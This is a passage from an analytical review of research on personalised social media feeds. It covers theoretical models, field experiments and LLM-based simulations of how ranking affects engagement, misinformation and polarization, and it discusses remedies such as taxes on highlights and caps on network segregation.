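Economists' standard remedy for an externality is a Pigouvian tax, named after Arthur Pigou, which makes whoever causes a cost pay for it. Germano and colleagues propose that the platform, rather than its users, should pay a tax of τ for each highlight. With H(η) as the total number of highlights, the platform would then maximise

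ENG(η) − τ × H(η)

and it would stop raising η at the point where

dENG/dη − τ × dH/dη = 0

The left-hand term is the engagement gained from a small increase in η, and the right-hand term is the extra tax. Germano and colleagues conclude that a higher tax leads the platform to choose a lower η, which reduces misinformation and polarization. The government would return the revenue to users as a fixed sum or spend it elsewhere. Germano and colleagues argue that the tax is practical because outsiders can observe and audit likes and shares, whereas taxing misinformation directly would require someone to judge content in real time.

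In their model, however, the tax doesn't work gradually. The number of clicks is fixed, so only highlights can change engagement, and the condition reduces to

(1 − τ) × dH/dη = 0

Highlights always rise with η, so this holds only when τ is exactly 1. Suppose a click and a highlight are each worth one cent to the platform. With a tax of 0.9 cents per highlight, the platform still earns 0.1 cents on each one and wants as many as possible, so it leaves η as high as before. With a tax of 1.1 cents, it loses money on each highlight and cuts η to 0. A gradual response needs an assumption that isn't in the model, such as the plausible one that each extra highlight is worth less to the platform than the one before.

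The tax is also poorly targeted, because it falls on highlights, while the harm in the externality argument comes from the weight that the ranking gives them. A platform that set η to 0 would still owe tax on every like, at the same rate for an accurate, moderate article as for an extreme one. Where everyone highlights equally often, a tax large enough to lower η would make the information that people read worse. Germano and colleagues suggest taxing only highlights on subjects such as politics and health, but somebody would then have to classify posts by subject. That is easier than judging whether posts are true, but it loses some of the simplicity that made the tax attractive.

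Germano and colleagues also warn that a platform might raise λ to win back the engagement it lost by lowering η. Misinformation would stay low, but the higher λ would undo some of the fall in polarization. This can't happen in their model, because personalisation raises engagement only by producing more highlights, which the platform would also pay tax on, and a platform that cares only about engagement would already have set λ to 1. The risk is greater on a real platform, where a better-fitted feed may also lengthen visits, and a tax on highlights wouldn't reduce the income from longer visits.

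Germano and colleagues therefore say that governments may need to regulate η and λ together, but they don't set out how. A regulator would need a separate measure for each. A platform could disclose η, the weight on likes and shares, as X has done. No platform has a single λ to report, so an auditor would have to compare how the same posts rank for left-leaning and right-leaning users. To do that, the auditor would have to find out or guess users' politics, or build test accounts that imitate such users. The regulator would also need to decide how much of a difference in ranking to allow, and it can't use the index to decide that without an agreed ψ.

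### When engagement misleads about what users want

The analysis so far treats engagement as a benefit to somebody. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) questions whether it benefits users. The paper compares a platform to a party host who puts out a bowl of potato chips. A guest may finish the bowl while wishing that someone would take it away, so a host who refills it because it is empty has misread what the guest wants.

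In their model, each user has two sets of preferences. An impulsive side, "system 1", carries on to the next post whenever the last one appealed to it. A considered side, "system 2", decides whether to visit at all, and whether to stay whenever system 1 isn't hooked. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones. Three numbers describe the posts:

- v is the average value of a post to system 2 while it is still interested, on a scale where the same time spent elsewhere is worth 1.
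- q, the "span", is the chance after each post that system 2 wants another.
- p, the "moreishness", is the chance that a post hooks system 1.

A visit has two phases. System 2 enjoys the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average. The user then has had enough but may be unable to stop, and scrolls through another p/(1 − p) posts that bring no benefit and waste time. On average, therefore:

Length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

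Net benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

Users know themselves well enough to stay away if the net benefit would be negative. The following figures use invented values, with v = 3 throughout:

| Posts on offer | Average posts per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| q = 1/2, p = 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Longer-lasting interest: q = 2/3, p = 0 | 3 | 6 |
| More moreish: q = 1/2, p = 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| Much more moreish: q = 1/2, p = 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
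| Slightly more again: q = 1/2, p = 0.85 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

A platform that sees visits lengthen from two posts to three can't tell from that alone whether its users' benefit has risen to 6 or fallen to 3. If it keeps making posts more moreish, visits grow longer until the user abruptly quits the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only moreishness, the posts that produce the longest visits leave the user with no net benefit.

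In their model, moreish posts can be good for users. If posts that hook system 1 are also more enjoyable, so that v = 3 + 2p in this example, the user does best at p = 1/2, with a net benefit of 5. More generally, they show that maximising engagement can fail users in only two ways. The posts may be more moreish than those that would serve the user best, or they may hold the user's interest for longer while being worth less, like a long series of instructional videos where one short one would do. If no posts are very moreish and all are worth about the same, maximising engagement is close to the best a platform can do for its users.

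This weakens the suggestion that ψ can represent users' enjoyment. If extra engagement comes from posts that people value, there is a trade-off between their enjoyment and the harms of polarization. If it comes from posts they feel compelled to read but don't value, users may both enjoy the platform less and suffer those harms, and a higher ψ would reward the platform for making them worse off. A fairer index would have separate terms for revenue and for the benefit users would recognise on reflection.

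The two models can't simply be combined, because users vary how much they like and share in one, and how long they stay in the other. Pressing a share button may be more deliberate than letting the next video play, but people also share things in anger and regret it. Kleinberg and colleagues also leave out politics and the degree of personalisation. A higher λ might raise v, by finding posts that people value, or p, by finding posts that they can't resist.

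Some evidence supports the more hopeful possibility. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), Donnelly and colleagues found in a large field experiment that personalised rankings substantially increased consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, compared with a bestseller list, although some consumers gained much more than others. People usually think harder about a purchase than about the next post, so the result may not carry over to social media.

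Kleinberg and colleagues also identify a problem that a tax would not fix. The platform in their model tries to make its users happy but fails because it can see only what they do. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), which builds on the same idea of two selves, further assumes that what people consume once system 1 takes over reveals nothing about which type of user they are. A platform that personalised from such behaviour would be fitting the feed to system 1 rather than system 2.

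A platform needs other evidence to find out whether its posts are valuable or just hard to stop reading. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how they feel about the time they just spent, and checking whether a change that lengthens visits also reduces the number of people who visit. A platform could also insert a suggested break into the feed. People who are still enjoying themselves will mostly carry on, while many of those who were only hooked will leave.

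## Other theoretical models of personalised feeds

In the model by Germano and colleagues, every user clicks on exactly one item, nobody can object to an item, nobody's opinion changes and no election follows. Other theorists have dropped one or more of these assumptions and reached different conclusions about personalisation. Some find that it spreads misinformation, whereas Germano and colleagues find almost no change in misinformation. Others find that a more personalised feed can make politics or online debate less polarized.

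### When users can object to an article

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2024), in *A Model of Online Misinformation*, describe articles that spread only if users share them. Each article argues for the left or the right on a question with a true answer, such as which of two candidates is better qualified. Users can see which side it takes and how reliable it looks, for example from its source and headline, but not whether it contains misinformation. Users are fully rational and judge the article by both its apparent reliability and their prior opinion, so a right-wing user is more inclined than a left-wing user to believe a right-wing article.

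Anyone who receives the article can share it, ignore it or "dislike" it, which means publicly calling it false. Users like to share truthful articles and would rather not share false ones. They also gain from every re-share by their contacts and lose from every dislike.

The platform wants as many people as possible to share. It controls the sharing network, which determines who sees what each user shares, and can mix the political camps or keep them apart. Keeping them apart resembles a high λ in the two-ranking model and has two opposing effects on sharing. An article that stays inside one camp reaches fewer people, but users in a like-minded network share more freely because they have less reason to fear a dislike.

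Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if a platform can place users accurately enough on the political scale, its best policy is one of two extremes. If an article's reliability is above a certain threshold, the platform connects everyone. Below the threshold, it cuts off the users most opposed to the article and lets the rest share it among themselves.

One of their numerical examples shows why. Half of the N users are left-wing and think there is a 25% chance that the right-wing answer is correct, while the other half are right-wing and put the chance at 75%. A right-wing article has a one-in-three chance of being truthful. (The text of the example calls truth and misinformation "equally likely", but its other numbers fit one in three.) Truthful articles always support the correct answer, and misinformation supports either side at random. By Bayes' rule, right-wing users then think the article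 is 43% likely to be truthful, and left-wing users think it is 20% likely. The expected payoff from sharing is

(2 × belief that the article is truthful − 1) + (re-shares − dislikes) ÷ 2N

| | Camps kept apart | Everyone connected |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wing user's own view of the article | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Re-shares from the right | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Dislikes from the left | 0 | −0.25 |
| Payoff from sharing | +0.11 | −0.14 |
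| Result | Half of all users share | Nobody shares |

If the article had an 80% chance of being truthful, both camps would be willing to share it in either network, and the platform would connect everyone to double its audience.

Acemoglu and colleagues measure welfare by how close users' beliefs end up to the truth. In this example, the article points to the correct answer 67% of the time, while the offline source that users read if they don't receive the article does so 80% of the time. The article's readers therefore learn a little from it, but less than they would have learned offline, so welfare falls as it spreads. Welfare rises as a reliable article spreads, and showing it to everyone is best for both the platform and society.

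One possible remedy is a legal cap on the ratio of links within camps to links between them. Acemoglu and colleagues state that for unreliable articles such a cap improves welfare as long as it is not too strict, but their own example gives a reason to doubt this. If a cap forces the platform to link each right-wing user to 10% of left-wing users as well as to everyone on the right, the expected dislikes reduce a right-wing user's payoff by only 0.025, so right-wing users still share the article. With 1,000 users, each left-wing user has about 50 links to people who shared it, so almost all of them receive it and its audience doubles. Right-wing users stop sharing only when they are linked to more than about 43% of the left. For this article, partial separation can therefore be worse than either full separation or full connection, when right-wing users still share it and almost everyone on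 the left receives it.

Removing misinformation can also backfire. If moderators delete 40% of it, users rightly trust what remains a little more. In the example, left-wing users then become willing to share the article as well, so the platform reconnects the camps. The average piece of misinformation, including those deleted, reaches 60% of users, up from 50%.

These results depend on users knowing who will see their posts. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform's algorithm is common knowledge, which is far from true of real feeds. Users who wrongly believed that their audience was mixed would hold back from sharing even inside a like-minded network, so unreliable articles would spread less than the model predicts.

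### Why misinformation rises in one model and not in another

Both models contain a true answer, two camps and a platform that wants engagement, yet only Acemoglu and colleagues find that separating the camps spreads misinformation. The main reason is that, in their sharing model, opponents are the people who stop bad articles, and separation removes them. In the two-ranking model, opponents can never push an article down. A left-wing user who opens a right-wing article and finds it absurd still adds a click to its popularity, so the platform doesn't remove a check on misinformation when it ignores opponents.

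How much people read also matters. In the two-ranking model, where each user clicks once, personalisation mostly replaces one item with another that is about equally wrong. In the sharing model, an unreliable article can reach half of all users or nobody, depending on the network. It also competes with better information outside the platform.

A third difference is that Acemoglu and colleagues let the platform choose a new network for every article. The platform separates the camps only when an article is unreliable, so separation and misinformation occur together. In the two-ranking model, λ is the same for accurate and inaccurate items.

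Real platforms have features of both models. X's published formula accounts for objections only through the chance that a particular viewer will object. Such a feed steers posts away from the people most likely to object to them, even if the platform never judges the posts' reliability. The formula doesn't show whether meeting fewer objections makes people share more carelessly.

In the sharing model, the platform separates the camps when an article's reliability falls below a threshold, which is higher when users' prior opinions are further apart or the article is more divisive. *AI and Social Media* (2025), by the same three economists, also models how platforms cause polarization. Recommendations that maximise engagement shield voters from views that would challenge them, so voters move apart and parties follow. Competition between parties also makes targeted advertising more attractive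 to platforms than subscriptions, and the advertisements polarize voters further.

### When opinions respond to the feed

The sharing model follows one article at a time. Over months or years, a feed might also change what its users think, and their new opinions would then change the feed.

Chitra and Musco (2020) model this loop in *Analyzing the Impact of Filter Bubbles on Social Network Polarization*. They start from a standard model of social influence, named after Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, in which people have a fixed inner opinion but express something closer to what they hear from others:

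Expressed opinion = (inner opinion + weighted sum of others' expressed opinions) ÷ (1 + total weight)

Chitra and Musco add a network administrator, who represents the platform and can change the weights by showing users more of some people and less of others. The administrator wants to reduce disagreement between people who hear from each other, on the assumption that users dislike it.

A simplified version with two equal camps shows how this can go wrong. The camps hold inner opinions of −1 and +1, and c is the total weight that each user gives to the other camp. Expressed opinions settle at −1/(1 + 2c) and +1/(1 + 2c). The weight on a user's own camp does not affect these values because its members all express the same opinion. Disagreement is c multiplied by the square of the gap between the camps' expressed opinions.

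| | Weight on the other camp (c) | Expressed opinions | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | ±0.33 | 0.44 |
| Just after the platform halves c | 0.5 | ±0.33 | 0.22 |
| After opinions adjust | 0.5 | ±0.50 | 0.50 |

Halving c immediately halves disagreement. But people who hear less from the other camp then drift back towards their inner opinions, and disagreement ends up higher than before the cut. A platform that takes opinions as given will respond by cutting c again. If it continues until c is 0, disagreement disappears, but the gap between the camps triples from 0.67 to 2.

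Chitra and Musco limit how far the administrator can change the network, but in simulations on networks from Reddit and Twitter, relatively small changes still created echo chambers and increased polarization. A slight change to the administrator's objective prevented most of this while barely increasing disagreement. The increase in polarization depends on people moving towards the opinions they read. If posts from opponents push people away instead, showing fewer of those posts would bring the camps closer.

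A feed can also harm users by showing them posts from which they learn almost nothing. In *Feed for Good?*, Lleonart-Anguix and Risco study users who learn about an uncertain question from one another's posts but also like to agree with the people they hear from. A platform that maximises engagement shows them posts by the people most similar to them. As the platform grows, it can find more people who are nearly identical to each user, until their posts contain almost nothing the user didn't already know. Lleonart-Anguix and Risco find that a chronological feed doesn't fix this well enough, and propose a feed that deliberately includes opposing views. Users in this model can be badly informed without reading anything false, so counting false posts would not detect the harm.

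### When candidates respond to the news

The policies on offer at an election may not diverge even if voters' reading and opinions do. In *The Politics of Personalized News Aggregation*, Hu, Li and Segal (2019) model an election between two candidates who care only about winning and who each choose a policy on a line from left to right. Voters care about these policies and about which candidate is fitter for office, but they don't know who is fitter. A news company without competitors condenses the available information about the candidates' fitness to hold as much of voters' attention as it can. Voters follow the news only if it improves their vote by enough to justify the effort.

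The news consists only of a recommendation to vote for one candidate or the other, since anything more would take effort without changing a vote. Everybody receives the same recommendation under "broadcast" news, while under personalised news the company designs a separate one for each type of voter.

Right-wing voters would choose the right-wing candidate without any news, so news is useful to them only if it sometimes persuades them to switch. Their personalised news usually endorses their own candidate, which changes their beliefs only a little, but occasionally endorses the opponent, which changes their beliefs a lot. The news is one-sided but doesn't mislead voters, because they understand how the company makes its recommendations and allow for it.

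News that strongly affects beliefs makes voters less responsive to policy, which lets candidates stand further apart. Hu and colleagues measure this with a voter's "policy latitude". For the right-wing candidate, it is

Latitude = −(voter's favourite policy) + (size of the belief shift after bad news about the candidate)

If the candidates stand further from the centre than this, the right-wing candidate can win the voter even after bad news by moving to the voter's favourite policy. With broadcast news, only the centrists' latitude matters. With personalised news, different groups receive different recommendations, so any group can decide the result unless centrists are a majority. The group with the smallest latitude then determines how far apart the candidates can stand.

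Personalisation can therefore push candidates apart or pull them together. The following figures come from solving the model for three equal groups of voters, whose favourite policies are invented. The solution assumes that the effort of following the news equals the average squared shift in belief, which is one of the measures of effort that Hu and colleagues allow.

| Favourite policies of left-wing and right-wing voters | Furthest candidate positions, broadcast news | Furthest candidate positions, personalised news |
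|---|---|---|
| −0.04 and +0.04 | −0.40 and +0.40 | −0.38 and +0.38 |
| −0.06 and +0.06 | −0.30 and +0.30 | −0.32 and +0.32 |

Personalised news brings the candidates slightly closer in the first row and drives them slightly further apart in the second. A company that broadcasts the same news to everyone has to keep left-wing and right-wing voters interested as well as centrists. As the left-wing and right-wing voters' policy preferences grow stronger, balanced news becomes less useful to them, and the company can keep them only by making the news less demanding. The news then affects beliefs less, and candidates have to stay closer to the centre. Personalised news doesn't face this constraint. It moderates the candidates because left-wing voters hear frequent but mild criticism of the right-wing candidate, who can still win them over with a more moderate policy.

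Using a different cost function, Hu and colleagues similarly find that personalisation is most likely to increase polarization when attention is costly and voters at the edges have strong policy preferences. They also find that when news is personalised, moving voters from the centre to the edges can bring candidates closer together, because candidates then have more to gain from appealing to the other side's voters. In the sharing model, by contrast, a more divided public gives the platform a stronger reason to separate the camps.

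Every type of voter pays more attention to personalised news than to broadcast news. In the second row of the table, attention rises from 0.09 to 0.25 among centrists and from 0.09 to 0.13 among the others. Voters make better choices as a result, but they don't gain overall, because the company adds information until the effort of following it cancels the benefit. If the candidates' positions stay the same, centrists go from a net gain of 0.06 to none. Kleinberg and colleagues reached a similar result for a platform that can make its posts harder to stop reading. Hu and colleagues find that perfect competition between news companies would correct this excess of information and reduce the distance between the candidates.

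### When users post for likes

In all these models, the posts or the information behind them exist before the platform decides who sees what. In *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (Kanik and Hakobyan, 2024, revised March 2026), users choose what to post. In the main version, each user has a fixed opinion that is left-wing (−b), neutral (0) or right-wing (+b), where b measures how intense the topic is. Users are happier when posts that match their opinion get likes and less happy when other posts do, especially posts far from their own view. They also want likes for their own posts, so they may be tempted to post something they don't believe.

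The desire for likes can make a platform look polarized even without personalised ranking. Kanik and Hakobyan first assume that each user's followers have the same mix of opinions as society. Suppose, for example, that a neutral user has 100 followers, of whom 40 are left-wing, 20 are neutral and 40 are right-wing, and that people like only posts that match their own opinion. A neutral post would get 20 likes and a partisan post would get 40. If neutral users care enough about likes, they all post partisan views, and the platform seems evenly split between left and right, although a fifth of its users are neutral and nobody has changed their mind. If 80 of the 100 followers were neutral, the same incentive would lead partisans to post neutral views, and society would look more united than it is.

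Kanik and Hakobyan describe a "popularity trap" in which each neutral user gains by posting a partisan view, but when all of them do so, none of them sees a post they agree with. On intense topics, they can end up worse off than if everyone had posted honestly. Discussing light topics on social media makes everyone better off than if nobody had discussed them there, while discussing an intense topic in a deeply divided society makes everyone worse off.

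Kanik and Hakobyan find that, in their model, algorithms that match users with content they prefer make the popularity trap less common and less harmful. For example, if the platform shows each post only to the 20 people most likely to like it, a neutral post and a partisan post get 20 likes each, so neutral users have no reason to pretend to be partisan. They conclude that such algorithms may reduce online polarization.

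This is compatible with the claim that personalisation widens the gap in what people read. Because each post goes to users who agree with it, left-wing and right-wing users would see fewer of each other's posts, so consumption polarization could rise even as the posts became more moderate. Kanik and Hakobyan also hold opinions fixed, which excludes the process in Chitra and Musco's model, where people who hear less from the other side move further from it in their opinions.

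### What variety costs in engagement

*Optimal Engagement-Diversity Tradeoffs in Social Media* (Baumann, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) calculates an upper limit on how much engagement a platform would lose by showing people more varied posts. In the model, users follow one another on a network like Twitter, and each has a fixed chance of reposting each type of post. In each round, users see posts that people they follow have reposted, plus at most one that the platform inserts. The platform controls only the inserted posts, and engagement is the number of reposts.

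Baumann and colleagues define diversity, δ, as the smallest number of posts of any type that any user sees in a round, on average. This is a demanding standard, because one user who never sees one type is enough to reduce it to 0. Suppose there are T types, each user's average chance of reposting across types is at least α, and no chance is higher than β. For any δ up to 1/T, guaranteeing that level of diversity costs the platform at most this share of its engagement:

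Tδ(1 − α/β)

The formula is easiest to understand for users who follow nobody. If the platform maximises only engagement, it always inserts posts of the user's favourite type, which the user reposts with probability β. To guarantee diversity, it must divide a share Tδ of its posts equally among all the types, and the user reposts these with an average probability of α. The loss in engagement is therefore Tδ(β − α), or Tδ(1 − α/β) as a share of β.

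For example, suppose users and posts are either left-wing or right-wing, and users repost 5% of posts from their own side and 1% from the other. If one post in ten has to come from the other side, engagement falls from 0.050 to 0.046 reposts per post, or by 8%. If left-wing posts are scored −1 and right-wing posts +1, the gap between the two camps' average feeds narrows from 2 to 1.6, or by 20%. The fall in engagement is small because users still repost some posts from the other side, and would be larger if they never did.

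Baumann and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to any network of followers, however reposts travel through it. They also calculate the loss for a real Twitter network, with four types of post identified from hashtags, and find it far below the limit. One likely reason is that the people users follow already supply some variety. If a user sees 0.05 posts per round from the other side from the people they follow, the platform can guarantee a diversity of 0.05 without inserting anything.

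This also affects whether a middle degree of personalisation can be best. The platform's problem is a linear programme, so each further step of diversity lowers the platform's objective by at least as much as the one before. The first steps may lower it very little and the last ones a lot, so a platform or regulator that values every step equally may do best to stop partway. In the earlier two-item example, the best choice was always at one end.

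The model does not measure users' welfare. It counts the posts users see, whether or not they read or believe them, and holds the chances of reposting fixed. The loss would grow over time if users tired of posts from the other side, and shrink if they became interested in them.

### How the predictions compare

The models' results are most consistent on engagement. In models that include it, matching posts more closely to users usually raises it, although Acemoglu and colleagues find the opposite for reliable articles, which get more engagement when everyone can see them. Results on polarization vary more, partly because some theorists measure it in what users read and others in users' opinions, candidates' policies or the posts themselves.

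| Model | Does personalisation raise engagement? | Does it raise polarization? | Does it raise misinformation? | Is a middle degree ever best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germano and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in what people read | Hardly | Not in the two-item example |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Yes for unreliable articles, no for reliable ones | Treated as a cause | Yes, for unreliable articles | Not for a platform that can target precisely; in the example, it is worst for users |
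| Chitra and Musco | Not modelled | Yes, in opinions | Not modelled | Possibly, since mild restraint costs little |
| Lleonart-Anguix and Risco | Yes | Yes, through echo chambers | Users learn less | Adding opposing views helps |
| Hu and colleagues | Yes | Sometimes, in candidates' policies | Not modelled | Main comparison covers only the two extremes |
| Kanik and Hakobyan | No clear prediction | It may reduce it, in what people post | Not modelled | No clear prediction |
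| Baumann and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in what people see | Not modelled | Yes, if variety is valuable |

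## Experiments on test platforms and in simulations

The theoretical models give different results largely because they are based on different assumptions about how people behave. Researchers can check some of these assumptions on a small artificial platform, where they can control the pool of posts, set the ranking and restart the same feed from scratch, none of which outsiders can do on Facebook or X.

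For *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2025) built a platform to test a version of the two-ranking model. The team includes Germano and Gómez, two of the model's three creators.

### A news list that reorders itself

Participants, all US residents, placed their own views on each of four topics (gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change) on a five-point scale from strongly left to strongly right. For each topic, they then saw a list of ten news articles about the same event, two from outlets at each of the five positions, and had to click on exactly one. Each headline was labelled left, centre or right. After opening an article, participants reported whether they would like or share it on social media, and these answers served as highlights.

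In the first experiment, 432 people saw the articles in random order. Each step up the list made an article 9% more likely to attract a click (β = 1.09), so the top place was about 2.2 times as attractive as the bottom one. This is a mild bias. In a list of 20, it would make the top place about five times as attractive as the bottom, compared with 69 times under the older formula used in Germano and colleagues' simulations.

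Participants also preferred articles that matched their own position. People at the extremes chose an exact match about 1.5 times as often as chance would predict, and centrists about twice as often. But centrists were not necessarily the most one-sided readers, because four articles were labelled left and only two centre. A strongly left-wing person who wanted any left-wing article would often pick a moderate-left one, which did not count as an exact match.

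Highlighting followed the U shape that the main model assumes. About 50% of strongly left-wing and 47% of strongly right-wing participants said they would have liked or shared what they read, compared with 30–40% of everyone else. But the U was much shallower than in Germano and colleagues' simulations, where people near the centre almost never highlight anything. Participants also only reported what they would do, and people may be more willing to say they would share an article than to share it in front of their friends.

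D'Ignazi and colleagues then put these estimates into simulations with many combinations of λ and η, running each combination 1,000 times. Raising either parameter widened the gap between what the camps read and made what people read more extreme. Personalisation had the stronger effect on the gap. In all four topics, full personalisation with no reward for highlights produced a wider gap than a large reward for highlights with no personalisation.

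Personalisation alone also made people's reading about as extreme as the reward for highlights did, or more so. But in the original model, λ hardly changes how extreme people's reading is, probably because users can choose only between left and right. The new version adds centrist articles, which a shared ranking puts near the top. Separate rankings push them down for left-leaning and right-leaning users, who then click more on articles from their own side, which are further from the centre.

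The second experiment tested two of these combinations on 1,534 people, with rankings that changed after every visit. One setting had no personalisation and no reward for highlights (λ = 0, η = 0). The other had full personalisation and a very large reward (λ = 1, η = 100), with separate rankings for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning users. The team ran three rankings for each topic and setting, 24 in all. Each ranking started in random order and received about 253 visits, one at a time. The team measured the last 200 clicks.

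| Topic | Extremism of what people read | Gap between left and right |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | Rose significantly, by the most | Rose, among the largest increases |
| Immigration | Rose significantly | Rose |
| Gender policies | Rose significantly | Did not rise |
| Climate change | Rose, but not significantly | Rose, among the largest increases |

In the personalised setting, left-leaning and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side and 15–20% less on centrist ones. Centrists' clicks did not change significantly. The average places of the articles, where 1 is the top and 10 the bottom, show how this happened:

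| Ranking | Extreme left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Extreme right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, no reward for highlights | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Personalised, left-leaning users | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Personalised, centrist users | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Personalised, right-leaning users | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

The shared ranking favoured the left, probably because participants' views on these topics leaned slightly that way. Right-leaning users therefore saw a bigger change than left-leaning users when they got their own ranking, like the outvoted right-leaning users in the earlier two-item example. Extreme-right articles rose from position 7.7 to 3.2 in their ranking. With a position bias of 1.09, that rise makes an article about 47% more attractive, so even a mild bias can noticeably change what people read.

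### What the live rankings leave open

The experiment with live rankings changed λ and η together, so it can't show how much of the effect came from personalisation. D'Ignazi and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests of all four combinations. Their view that personalisation is the main cause of the gap rests on the simulations, which they could compare with people's behaviour only at the two settings used in the experiment. The experiment also tested only extreme values of λ and η.

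The statistical tests probably make the results look more certain than they are, because they treat clicks as independent when clicks within one ranking depend on each other. If the first few visitors happen to push an extreme article to the top, later visitors will click on it more often, so 200 clicks may partly reflect the chance choices of those first few visitors. D'Ignazi and colleagues add a check that groups the clicks into blocks, but blocks from the same ranking are still affected by the same early clicks.

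The safest method would treat each ranking as one observation. But with three rankings per setting, there are only 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three. Even if all three personalised rankings were more extreme than all three shared ones, a one-tailed test based on these divisions would give a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05, which just misses the team's threshold for significance. The evidence is stronger across the four topics together, because extremism rose in all of them and the gap widened in three. The result for any single topic, including the missing effect on gender policies, could easily be due to chance.

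The team assigned each article the political position that Ground News, a website that classifies news sources, gives its outlet. Participants broadly agreed with these labels, but they often judged articles from extreme outlets to be moderate. Some of the increase in extreme reading may therefore have come from people reading a partisan outlet's ordinary report of the same event.

The experiment also tests only half of the claimed trade-off. Everyone had to click once per topic, so total clicks could not rise, and D'Ignazi and colleagues don't report whether people highlighted more in the personalised setting, although they collected that data. The experiment therefore provides no evidence for their conclusion that personalisation and engagement optimisation are "effective at capturing attention". It also didn't measure whether opinions changed.

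### From what people watch to what they think

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, measured opinions in four experiments on a site they built to look like YouTube, with 8,883 participants in total. In three of the experiments, participants started with an assigned video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each from four recommendations. A "balanced" system recommended two videos from each side, while a "slanted" system recommended three from the same side as the last video and one from the other. Sessions averaged 23 minutes, and participants answered questions about their views a week before and immediately afterwards.

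Across the three experiments, the slanted system raised the share of liberal videos among those liberals chose to watch by 6 percentage points and lowered it among those conservatives chose by 12 points. Most of this reflects which videos were offered, since people choosing at random would have shifted by about 12 points.

The slanted system hardly changed people's policy views. Liu and colleagues scored these views from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and compared the two systems among liberals, conservatives and two groups of moderates in each experiment. Only two of the twelve comparisons showed a clear effect, both in the same minimum-wage experiment. Under the slanted system, conservatives became 0.03 more conservative than under the other system, and moderates who had started with a conservative video became 0.05 more conservative. Dislike of the other party and trust in the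 media also barely changed. The experiments were large enough to reliably detect effects of about 0.02 to 0.04, so a large immediate effect is unlikely.

The videos themselves could persuade people. Liu and colleagues randomly assigned moderates a liberal or conservative opening video. Under the slanted system, those who started with the conservative video ended up with more conservative views than those who started with the liberal one. Under the balanced system, the two groups' views were not measurably different. This suggests that slanted recommendations can move similar people apart when they start with different videos, which is close to what critics of personalised feeds fear. The evidence is weak, though, because a clear difference under one system but not the other doesn't prove that the systems' effects differ.

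In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either became steadily more extreme or stayed at the same level. The type of sequence made no detectable difference to people's views, which counts against the popular idea that YouTube "rabbit holes" radicalise viewers, at least within one session.

Liu and colleagues also provide a little evidence on engagement. Among moderates, slanted recommendations lengthened sessions by 7.3 minutes after a liberal opening video in one experiment, and shortened them by 4.9 minutes after a conservative one in another. The researchers suggest that these moderates may have been somewhat liberal. If so, both results fit the theory that people engage more when recommendations suit them better. But the other four comparisons among moderates showed no clear change.

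A feed might affect how people see a debate before it affects their position on it. In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, Donkers and Ziegler (2025) gave 122 people ten minutes on a site resembling X, where 30 AI-written accounts had been arguing about universal basic income. Participants saw the debate as more emotional and more about group identity when the accounts were extreme and confrontational than when they were moderate and cooperative. The accounts' opinions and tone changed together, so either could be responsible.

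### Simulated users who divide without a personalised ranking

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated the users as well as the platform. A language model played each of the 500 users, working from a "persona", a short description based on a real person's answers to the American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters. The simulated users posted about the news, reposted and followed one another. Each saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular ones from elsewhere. The platform did not predict what any individual would like.

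The users still split into camps. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the E–I index:

E–I index = (links between parties − links within parties) ÷ (all such links)

Only about 8% of links crossed party lines, giving an average E-I index of −0.84. The top 10% of users held 75–80% of all followers. More partisan users tended to have slightly more followers (correlation 0.11).

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems may come less from algorithms than from how people share posts and follow each other. They describe their basic platform as free of recommendation algorithms, but half of every feed consisted of posts chosen for their popularity. Their chronological version is a better test because it showed the newest posts instead. Attention became much more equal, and the most-followed user averaged 56 followers instead of 203. But users were just as likely to follow their own side,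 and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger.

The researchers tried five other changes. One of them, showing users more posts from political opponents, had little effect. The most successful change promoted posts that scored highly for empathy and reasoning, and it raised the share of links between parties to about 13%.

*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026), a later study co-written by one of the same researchers, gives a reason to doubt these results. It used the same simulation but changed the personas. The original personas contained statements such as "You are a strong Democrat" and lists of people and groups that the user loved or hated. With these personas, almost no links crossed party lines, even when the feed favoured posts from opponents. When Michailidis and colleagues removed the lists, party labels and past votes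 but kept users' ideology and main concerns, the share of links between parties rose towards 21.5%, the rate that another team had found among US state legislators on Twitter.

The personas were also polarized before they saw any posts. Every simulated Democrat described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every simulated Republican said the same of Democrats. No ranking could do much to bring such users together, so Larooij and Törnberg's changes may have failed more because of the personas than because of how social media works. However, Michailidis and colleagues don't claim that their milder personas are correct, because no version matched all the real-world figures they checked.

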